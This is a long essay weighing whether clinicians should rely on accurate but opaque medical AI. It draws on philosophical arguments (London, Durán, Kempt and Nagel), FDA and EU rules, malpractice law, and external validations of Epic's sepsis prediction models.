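London thinks medicine cannot meet the common expectation that experts justify their advice by citing causes. A structural engineer can work out what load a bridge will bear from its materials and location, because engineers know the relevant causes fairly completely. Doctors usually don't have that knowledge when they choose a treatment. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen quote other writers who give metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery as further examples.

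These examples show that doctors can manage without explanations. London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Similar confidence in theory led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, and these treatments harmed the women. In a trial of beta-carotene and retinol for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed lung cancer and died more often than the control group.

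Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too. Patients in a clinic tend to differ from those in trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and much else without being able to say exactly how. London points out that a program is easier to check. A hospital can run it on thousands of stored scans and count the errors, which it can't do with a doctor's intuition.

London concludes that careful testing should count for more than explanation wherever causal knowledge is limited, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models endangers patients. He allows an exception if there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

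The historical cases support part of this conclusion. Trials exposed the errors about mastectomy and beta-carotene, so theory is a poor substitute for testing. But a doctor might reasonably want an explanation even from a system that has passed its tests. London's main reply is that she may have to give up accuracy to get it. He also thinks people are tempted to mistake correlations for causes when they can read a model. In his example, a model associates a negative cocaine test with a higher risk of hospital readmission. A doctor who can see this association still doesn't know what the negative test indicates, or what she could change to keep the patient out of hospital.

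### Whether lithium is a fair comparison

Chan, who holds that good care requires doctors to explain their decisions, thinks the lithium example is a poor analogy for a black box. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. He has unstable moods, and the drug helped people like him in trials. If the trials had included hardly anyone of his age or ethnicity, she might not prescribe it. With a black box, she can't tell which facts about the patient affected the output. Even if the developers used data from people of his age, she doesn't know whether his age made a difference.

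Not knowing how lithium acts on the body is different from not knowing why a black box picked out a particular patient. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she compares him with the people in a trial. The patients on whom the system was tested matter even more, because its error rates come from them. If those rates hold for people like her patient, she has the same kind of reason to rely on the output as the trials give her to prescribe lithium.

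Chan's reply is more persuasive for treatment recommendations. If published trials show that the recommended treatment works for the patient's condition, the doctor can confirm the recommendation herself, which Chan permits. But a system that combines many data sets may recommend a drug that nobody has tried for that condition. The doctor then has no evidence comparable to the lithium trials. London's standard would not allow her to rely on the recommendation either, unless somebody had tested the system for that purpose.

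Their real disagreement is over cases where such a test exists. If researchers randomly assigned patients to the system's recommendations or to usual care, and the first group did better, London would let doctors follow the system. Chan would still object, except in desperate cases, because the doctor could not explain to the patient why this treatment suits him.

### How to trust a process that nobody can inspect

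*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives a more general account of how people can know something from a process they can't check. The paper is about computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for a person to survey. Its theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics.

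Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable, meaning its results are trustworthy most of the time. The evidence for this can come from outside the program. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result depends on some simplification in the model. Staff can consider how well the methods used to build and run such programs have worked before, and specialists can judge the program and its results.

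Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would give doctors a better reason to trust an algorithm. To explain why a program classified a mole as a melanoma, developers may add a second program that relates the mole's size, shape and colour to the result. The doctor then has to trust that the second program describes the first correctly, and she usually can't inspect either program. This objection doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as a further sign of reliability. At one point they even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

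A bigger problem is that "most of the time" is too coarse a measure to set the system's weight. In the first hospital of the cough case, the system is correct for about 900 of every 1,000 patients, but only half of its positive results are correct. In the second hospital, it is correct for about 690 of every 1,000, which is still most of the time, but a positive result there should not lead to treatment. Knowing that the system is generally reliable can't replace knowing the likelihood ratio and the prior probability.

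A high accuracy score may not establish that a system is reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It reached an AUROC of 0.95. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level, which suggests that the original labels matched some pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial features alone are no basis for that belief. He adds that developers can inflate accuracy through their choice of data and settings. He therefore judges reliability by scientific practice and other researchers' scrutiny as well as by technical performance.

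This makes computational reliabilism stricter than the view that accuracy alone should set the weight. It also allows background theory to count again as a reason to reject an accurate system, and London's examples show the danger of that. A surgeon who was sure that only radical mastectomy prevented recurrence could have dismissed an accurate program that favoured smaller operations. It would be safer to test the face classifier on new photographs from other sources. If it had learned some quirk of how the original pictures were collected, its accuracy would probably drop sharply.

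Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable output is enough to justify treatment. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. In the threshold model, these doctors accept the same probability but have different treatment thresholds.

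Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of this case compelling but still saw reasons for fear, and pointed to the gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, agreed that how much weight black boxes should have in treatment decisions was "still an open question". They explained that different signs of reliability support different degrees of trust, but did not rank the signs. Their theory can therefore justify trusting an opaque system without settling how much weight a doctor should give its output.

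### When a clinician makes the decision

Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus among the 34 publications they reviewed and no trend over time. They themselves conclude that a system need not explain its output if a clinician makes the decision and uses everything else she knows about the patient.

Their best argument concerns consent. Doctors often diagnose conditions whose cause is unknown, and reach some diagnoses only by ruling out alternatives. By one estimate that Blackman and Veerapen cite, up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Hardly anyone concludes that these patients can't consent to treatment, so it is hard to see why a diagnosis from a black-box algorithm would prevent consent.

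Black-box algorithms have also been compared to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors weigh them against the patient's circumstances. This shows that doctors can use advice without being bound by it. It does little to show how much weight the advice deserves, since doctors may well give too much weight to guidelines that rest only on opinion.

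They also argue that if the clinician has other information about which treatment to choose, she can explain her choice without the system's reasons, and if she has none, she can't assess those reasons anyway. The second claim doesn't always hold. In the sepsis case from the previous section, a nurse with no opinion about the patient's risk could still have noticed that the rating relied on the patient's heart rate, and that the patient was taking beta-blockers.

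Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that explainability can't improve performance. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best one overall. This is true of the best possible algorithms, but a hospital has to choose among existing products, and the most accurate of those may be explainable.

They do reject autonomous black boxes, which act without a clinician's decision. They read the European fundamental right to free and informed consent to treatment as ruling out such systems. They also find compelling the argument that fairness requires letting patients understand and challenge decisions about their care. If a clinician decides, the patient can ask for the clinician's reasons and appeal. But a hospital could also let patients have a clinician re-examine any automated decision. The fairness argument therefore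 supports a right to human review more clearly than a ban on every autonomous use.

Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and use it to question whether explanations help doctors correct a system's mistakes. That evidence also casts doubt on the protection they expect from the clinician. If she can't recognise a wrong output, her approval may preserve the patient's right to appeal without making the decision safer.

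### From a correct diagnosis to a better outcome

The comparison with lithium has another weakness, which would remain even if explanations were useless. In a drug trial, researchers assign some patients to the drug and others to a placebo or another treatment, then compare how the groups fare. This estimates the drug's effect on patients, whatever the mechanism. In an accuracy study, researchers compare a system's outputs with a reference diagnosis, such as a laboratory result or a specialist panel's verdict. The outputs don't change anyone's treatment, so the study can't show whether using the system helps patients.

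London's argument therefore also needs the premise that acting on the more accurate output leaves patients better off. This is true only if clinicians act on the output and the additional patients whom the system correctly identifies benefit from treatment.

Suppose the clinic's old test found 70 of the 100 infected patients in every thousand, and the black box finds 90. Each test produces 90 false alarms. If treatment brings the 20 additional patients the usual four units of benefit, the new system is worth an extra 80 units. But the old test may have missed these patients because their infections were mild, and they may be people who would have recovered without treatment. In that case, treatment gives them only side effects, at one unit of harm each, and the more accurate system leaves the thousand patients 20 units worse off than the old test would.

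The other condition can also fail. Hatherley and colleagues, who stress that doctors may ignore systems they don't understand, cite the philosopher Thomas Grote's point that better diagnostic accuracy doesn't by itself imply better outcomes. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine. One said it didn't have to be very accurate. A more accurate system might change little for these pathologists' patients. In 2022, Hatherley and colleagues noted a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems had benefited patients. Researchers have since run more trials that measure outcomes directly.

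London only partly supplies the missing premise. He recommends that researchers compare a system with standard care in prospective trials that measure clinically meaningful outcomes before hospitals adopt it. A system that did well in such a trial would have much the same kind of support as lithium. But his case against simpler models relies on accuracy alone. He rightly points out that less accurate tests can lead to avoidable illness and death, but the example of the mild infections shows that more accurate tests can also do harm. The premise is most plausible when a new system finds the same kind of patients as the old test, and trials have already shown that treatment helps them. If the system finds a new kind of patient, researchers need to test whether treatment helps that group.

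None of this favours interpretable models over opaque ones. Accuracy studies of interpretable models leave the same question open, as do studies of how often doctors diagnose correctly. If an opaque model and an interpretable one would find the same kind of patients, lead to the same treatment and be used by doctors in the same way, the more accurate one is still the better choice.

### Weight only within the tested use

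Letting measured accuracy set an algorithm's weight also limits that weight. London wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the system on several data sets and identify the circumstances in which it starts to fail. Hospitals should keep checking its performance after they adopt it.

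At the first hospital, the clinician can multiply the odds of disease by 9 when an adult with a persistent cough tests positive. If she runs the same program on a feverish child, the child may also test positive, but she has no measured likelihood ratio to apply. She doesn't know how much weight the result deserves, so it can't justify treatment.

A well-known study of pneumonia shows that the right weight can also differ between two uses in the same hospital. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) examined models that predicted which patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

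London replies that the network was right about who was likely to die under standard care, which was what its data could be used to predict. Its score might deserve considerable weight when a hospital was looking for patients who needed more than standard care, but it deserved none when the hospital was deciding who could safely do without intensive care.

This restriction works only if someone notices that the two questions differ. A test on old hospital records would have missed the problem, because patients with asthma really did die less often in those records. London expects that with fuller data about treatment, even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. But if hospitals had admitted nearly every patient with asthma to intensive care, the records would contain few cases to learn this from. With a readable model, developers could see the odd result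 for asthma before any patient came to harm, and then test the system for the decision they had in mind. So developers have a reason to look inside a system before hospitals use it, even if doctors don't need an explanation for each patient.

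## Limits that depend on the task and the stakes, and the rules now in force

Even a well-tested system will sometimes contradict a doctor, and its test results don't determine what she should do next. Several philosophers propose limits that depend on whether doctor and system agree, how urgent the decision is, and whether a mistake would be reversible. Two decisions help to compare these proposals. One is whether to give the woman with the cough a short course of antibiotics, which she can stop if she turns out not to need it. The other is whether to take an unconscious patient off a ventilator, after which he will probably die.

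### A second opinion from a machine

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from how doctors consult each other. A patient may ask another doctor to check a diagnosis, a doctor may ask a colleague, or the rules may require a second reading, as they do in German breast cancer screening. Kempt and Nagel treat the two doctors as peers, meaning experts of equal standing who judge the same evidence. If a peer disagrees, the doctor in charge should become less confident and should not dismiss the other opinion without a reason. The two then try to resolve the disagreement by exchanging reasons.

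A program can't take part in that exchange, because the doctor's arguments won't change its output. If she adjusts the settings until the result looks sensible, she has only made the program confirm her own view. Kempt and Nagel doubt that post-hoc explanations will solve this, because the doctor has to read her own assumptions into them. So when an output conflicts with her view, she can neither confirm it nor properly explain why she rejects it.

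Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" avoids this position. A doctor may go ahead if the system confirms her diagnosis, but must consult another doctor if it contradicts her. If only one of them finds an infection, for example, she asks a colleague before deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic. They wrote the rule for diagnoses, but it extends naturally to the ventilator case, where a prediction that the patient won't recover could not override a more hopeful doctor unless she consulted a second doctor. They make an exception for places without doctors, where the need for care outweighs worries about responsibility.

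To defend the rule, Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her and dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right about responsibility, but his opinion is still evidence, and if he was usually right when they disagreed, she should revise her estimate.

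The rule's main weakness is that it requires no further check when doctor and system agree, even though they can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) call this "false confirmation". Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, applying to agreement as well as disagreement.

The cough case shows how large this problem can be. Suppose the doctor reads the same chest image as the system and is equally accurate, with 90% sensitivity and specificity. If their errors were independent, they would disagree about 180 of every 1,000 patients and both be wrong about only 10. If their errors overlapped as much as those of the two programs that read the same image in the earlier example, they would disagree about only 48 patients and both be wrong about 76. The rule would then send far fewer patients to a second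 doctor because it would catch fewer mistakes.

A false alarm shared by the doctor and the system causes one unit of harm in the antibiotic case, but in the ventilator case it could kill the patient, and the rule would let the doctor act on it without asking anyone else. A safer version would require a second doctor, or evidence from another source, before any irreversible step, whether or not the system agreed.

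Kempt and Nagel also foresee that doctors may look at the output first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their paper, they suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. This would help keep her judgement independent but lose some of the speed that makes these systems attractive.

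### Whether an opaque system can be a peer

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes their definition of peer disagreement as a dispute between two parties who are equally competent in some domain. It also quotes their question of how much weight the clinician should give the algorithm's diagnosis in such a dispute.

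They say that deferring would seem reasonable, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts and been tested against them. But they also think the dermatologist will struggle to judge the matter without knowing how the algorithm reached its result. They conclude that such algorithms bring trade-offs in what doctors can know and in ethics, and do not straightforwardly improve decisions.

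If the doctor has no special evidence about the woman with the cough, the argument from many experts supports following the system and prescribing the antibiotic. It equally supports following a prediction about the ventilator patient, because it doesn't depend on the stakes. Any extra caution has to be justified by the ethical side of the trade-off, which includes the doctor's duty to explain to a family why she stopped treatment.

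The opinions of many experts are also less reassuring if the experts share a mistake. When most surgeons believed in radical mastectomy, an algorithm trained on their recommendations would have recommended it too. Doctors have more reason to trust an algorithm tested against later facts, such as laboratory results or survival, than one tested against other doctors' judgments.

Treating the system as a peer can also produce the wrong probability. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one version of the "peer model" that adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities and rescales the sum, which amounts to averaging them. In the cough case, the physical sign gave a probability of 31% and the image gave 50%. Their average is about 40%, half the 80% that Bayes' rule gave. If the treatment threshold were 60%, a doctor who used the average would withhold a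 treatment that the evidence supports.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) focuses on this difference between the evidence available to clinicians and to AI systems. In its hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor him without drugs because he is stable and has told her he fears another bleed. The system has compared him with many similar patients, while Dr Parker has seen and listened to him.

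Pozzi and colleagues reject any fixed rule for such a case. Deferring to the system ignores what only Dr Parker knows, while the information the system can add is lost if Dr Parker overrules it. Calling a second doctor takes time the patient may not have, and that doctor might propose yet another treatment. They suggest that Dr Parker could instead repeat a test, gather more evidence or settle on a shorter course of anticoagulants.

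The shorter course is a doubtful example because it could expose the patient to bleeding without protecting him well against the clot. A compromise between two treatments isn't necessarily safer than either, so it needs its own evidence. The advice to find out where a disagreement comes from is more useful. If Dr Parker has information that the system lacks, she should add it to the estimate. If her risk estimates match the system's and the disagreement is over how to weigh a bleed against a clot, the patient's own view should decide.

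Pozzi and colleagues criticize official guidelines for letting humans overrule AI "when necessary" without explaining when that is. But they conclude that no standard protocol can cover all disagreements, which leaves doctors with much the same problem. A hospital could at least adopt default rules for common situations and let doctors depart from them if they give a reason.

Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too, as London noted, and the education researchers Bearman and Ajjawi conclude that clinicians should learn to work with opacity instead of trying to remove it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (October 2026) accepts that doctors can be opaque but disputes this conclusion for diagnosis, partly because doctors can question a colleague and hold her accountable. This difference matters most when somebody has to answer for a decision, but it doesn't show that a colleague's unexplained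 opinion should change a diagnostic estimate more than the output of an equally accurate program.

### Weighing accuracy, seriousness and urgency together

Some ethicists who have written a paper on when black-box AI is justifiable in healthcare would not give explainability automatic priority. Their 2026 post on the blog of the journal Big Data & Society lists accuracy, bias, seriousness, urgency and human involvement as other considerations. They argue that in urgent or serious cases, a faster and more accurate decision can save lives even if nobody can follow the reasoning.

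On this view, the doctor may act on an accurate but opaque output if a patient could die while she waits for an explanation. The decision about the antibiotic is usually less urgent, so she has time to look for other evidence. But a mistake would also do little harm, so good accuracy and a brief review could be enough. Taking a patient off a ventilator is extremely serious but often not urgent, so the emergency argument for accepting opacity mostly doesn't apply. Accuracy would have to be very high, and people would have to be closely involved in the decision.

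The main objection is that higher stakes make accuracy more valuable but also make an unexplained mistake harder to accept. A doctor can't determine from a list of considerations which of these matters more in a particular case, and two careful people could use the same list to defend opposite decisions.

In the threshold model, raising the stakes doesn't change how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense, unless it also changes the ratio of benefit to harm. In the cough case, with its four units of benefit and one of harm, the threshold would stay at 20% if both figures were a hundred times larger.

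Higher stakes increase the value of checking. At a 50% probability of infection, treating yields an expected gain of 1.5 units per patient. A perfect further test would raise this to 2 units, because the doctor would treat only infected patients. If the test caused one unit of harm through discomfort and delay, that harm would outweigh the half unit gained. With stakes a hundred times larger, the same test would gain 50 units and still cause only one unit of harm. This is a good argument for further testing before an irreversible step, but it applies equally to an interpretable model with the same error rates.

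Hospitals face a related choice about whether to adopt a system at all. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026), in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?*, offer a decision procedure for introducing black-box systems. They note that interpretable alternatives may be impossible for generative AI and language models. A hospital that accepts only interpretable models may therefore have to do without these tools.

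### Ending treatment as futile

Doctors call a treatment futile when it is very unlikely to work or when the quality of life it would preserve seems too poor to justify it. Families often disagree, and in intensive care the decision usually determines whether the patient lives. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether AI could help with these decisions in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026). A system might predict survival, estimate what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, or compare the cost of treatment with its likely benefit.

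Prince and colleagues require the system to be at least as accurate as the alternatives, but don't think accuracy is enough. For example, if patients would rather have relatives speak for them than a more accurate program, respect for autonomy may rule the program out. Doctors or courts must keep final responsibility for life-and-death decisions. A prediction may inform the discussion about the ventilator but may not settle it. These conditions would be easy to meet for the antibiotic, where the doctor can use a well-tested output as one piece of evidence and watch how the patient responds.

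How much weight a prediction should carry also depends on how the hospital defines futility. A more accurate prognosis should count considerably if the definition gives priority to medical judgement, but it may matter little if the definition gives priority to the patient's wishes. Some patients reasonably want a treatment with a 1% chance of success when the alternative is certain death, and greater accuracy cannot settle whether that chance is too low.

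Opacity is a particular concern here because many futility disputes begin when families don't know what the doctors expect or whether the real reason for stopping treatment is cost. Prince and colleagues still think that better accuracy may outweigh the loss of transparency. An accurate forecast can help a family choose in line with the patient's values. Families can't learn from it why the hospital wants to stop treatment, but the hospital can disclose its motive without understanding how the algorithm works.

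A more serious objection is that the system may be less accurate than it appears. When doctors judge treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient dies, and the death appears to prove them right. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients with a certain injury would survive with full treatment. Doctors stop treating 80 of them, all of whom die, and 2 of the remaining 20 survive. The records now show a survival rate of 2%, and a model trained on them will underestimate the chance of survival with full treatment. It will still score well when tested on such records, because even a program that predicted death for everyone would be right in 98% of cases.

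An ordinary test on past records would not reveal the mistake, which is a problem for the view that measured accuracy should determine how much weight a prediction gets. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the example, a model trained only on the 20 patients who stayed on treatment would find the correct rate of 10%. But doctors tend to continue treating the patients who look strongest, so such a model could be too optimistic. Until researchers can separate the effect of the injury from the effect of stopping treatment, a prediction of death deserves less weight than its test score suggests.

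### The American test of independent review

United States law addresses some of these questions by defining which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted certain decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the chest-image system in the cough case would not qualify even if it were fully explainable.

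Software that works from other patient data can qualify if it meets further conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the one closest to the philosophical dispute. One purpose of the software must be to let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient.

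An opaque risk score will have difficulty meeting this condition. Failing it doesn't make the score illegal, but the developer loses the exemption and has to comply with the FDA's rules for devices. The phrase "rely primarily" refers to weight, but it applies to the software's intended use, not to what a doctor does with it. If a hurried doctor accepts every recommendation from exempt software without reading the reasons, this provision doesn't penalise her. The test therefore requires that clinicians be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, but it doesn't limit how far an output may change their estimates.

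The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software, a policy called "enforcement discretion", if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute.

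The change makes it more important that doctors can review a recommendation. A doctor shown three ranked options can at least compare them, but a doctor shown only one has to think of the alternatives herself. If she also can't follow the reasons for the recommendation, she has little to review.

The FDA also considers urgency in its examples. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking history, can be exempt. If it predicts an imminent event or uses unvalidated inputs, it becomes a regulated device. Regulating predictions of imminent events is compatible with the argument that urgency can justify opacity. A doctor in an emergency has little time to examine an output, which is a good reason to test the system thoroughly beforehand.

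Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that FDA guidance explains the agency's current thinking but doesn't create legally enforceable duties. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the FDA issued the revised guidance without seeking public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI, yet the document doesn't specifically mention AI. The test for both a deep network and a simple formula is therefore whether a professional can review the basis of the advice.

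### European and Australian rules

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, although these requirements don't yet apply to such devices. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply information about its accuracy. This doesn't necessarily require that anyone be able to trace how the system reached a particular result. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all.

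Pozzi and colleagues group Article 14 with other texts that let humans overrule AI, including guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association. They worry that this approach leaves no room for a middle course and could lead doctors to reject good advice. They cite a roller coaster accident at Alton Towers that seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system, but acknowledge a lack of documented medical cases of this kind. They also read too much into Article 14, which allows people to override an output but does not require them to. Dr Parker could comply by following the system, rejecting it or taking it partly into account.

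Articles 13 and 14 therefore guarantee information and a chance to intervene, but neither limits how much weight an output can carry. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to doing so. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A program that withdrew treatment by itself would directly raise the question of whether this right applies.

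A doctor's signature may not always be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If courts applied the same reasoning to medicine, a hospital whose doctors routinely approved a risk score could fall under Article 22, depending on how much weight the doctors actually gave the score.

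Some writers on medical AI say Australia prohibits black-box systems in healthcare. According to the post for Big Data & Society, Australia and Europe prohibit such systems only "without adequate transparency". A developer might be able to meet that condition by disclosing the system's purpose, training data and test results. The narrower wording is clearly more accurate for Europe, since the AI Act regulates high-risk systems and doesn't ban them for being opaque. It is also the safer reading for Australia unless somebody can point to an Australian rule that excludes opaque systems as such.

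### Who answers for a mistake

None of these rules covers a doctor's liability for following bad advice or rejecting good advice. That is a matter for malpractice law, under which liability broadly depends on whether her care fell below the standard expected of a competent doctor and whether this harmed the patient.

The standard affects how much weight a doctor can prudently give an output. Suppose a system recommends the usual dose of a drug. If the doctor follows it, she can cite both the advice and ordinary practice in her defense. If she gives a different dose and the patient suffers, she has to explain why she departed from both. Suppose instead that the system recommends an unusually low dose because of something in the patient's records. If she follows it and the patient gets worse, she has departed from ordinary practice for reasons she may be unable to explain. If she gives the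 usual dose, her decision is easier to defend, even if the system was right.

The law can thus encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors would then ignore an accurate system in many of the cases where it could help most. This incentive would weaken if following a well-tested system became part of ordinary practice, because doctors would then need a reason to reject its advice.

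Kempt and Nagel discuss the argument that a doctor who makes a mistake by following an accurate, certified system is somewhat less responsible for it. They insist that the system's record doesn't relieve her of the duty to make a diagnosis herself, since otherwise nobody could be held responsible. Professional guidance is similar. Ibrahim and Hudson object that this puts clinicians under ethical strain when they have no realistic way to question the output. A hospital that buys a system and a vendor that withholds information about it often have more control than the doctor over whether she can question its output.

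*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (March 2026) compares several ways to resolve a disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm. Letting the algorithm decide is quick and consistent but may neglect the patient's circumstances. A second doctor can consider those circumstances but takes time and money and may have biases too. The patient could decide, but it is unreasonable to ask patients to choose between two authorities when they can't assess either. The paper leaves the decision with the clinician, who has a legal duty to act in the patient's best interests, and makes the choice of procedure depend on the clinical context.

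The point about patients weakens Chan's suggestion that a doctor might let the patient resolve such a disagreement, but it doesn't refute it. A patient can decide which risk he would rather take without working out whether the doctor or the system is right, if the doctor can tell him how often each has been right in similar cases and how each mistake would harm him. But the doctor can only do this if someone has measured those rates in patients like him, and a legal right to review or override an output doesn't ensure that anyone has.

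## Whether published accuracy holds for a given hospital and patient

A system's published error rates come from particular patients in particular hospitals. London would have doctors weigh an output by those rates only within the use for which the system was tested, so a doctor has to know whether her patients fall within that use. Critics of opaque systems add that if accuracy drops when a system moves to a new hospital and nobody can see why, she can't tell which of her patients it will fail.

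### The first Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

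Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis program. Wong and colleagues found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The program raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so an alert should hardly change a doctor's mind about whether a patient has sepsis. The program caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them.

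Much of the gap came from how Epic labeled who had sepsis, and when, in the data it used to build the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting signs that a doctor had already acted. Kamran and colleagues (2024), cited by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment began.

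Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. But a doctor needs the warning before she acts, so the Michigan test is closer to how hospitals would use the model.

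The Epic sepsis model's failure is weak evidence against complex models, because the model was a form of logistic regression. Epic kept the details secret, but a trained person could have read the formula if Epic had published it. She would have seen antibiotics among the inputs and might have guessed the problem, but she could not have worked out from the formula that the model would miss two thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan.

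### One product in four health systems

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and is harder to interpret. Hospitals can also adjust it using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. Epic had also corrected earlier flaws in the method, so the added complexity may not explain the improvement. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

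The new version's performance still varied a good deal between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the researchers had to set the cut-off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or get too many alerts. The reported specificities imply that an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.5 in Michigan and about 15 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. A doctor who moved from Cleveland to Michigan and kept using the Cleveland ratio would put a typical flagged patient's probability of sepsis at 39%, when it was 13%.

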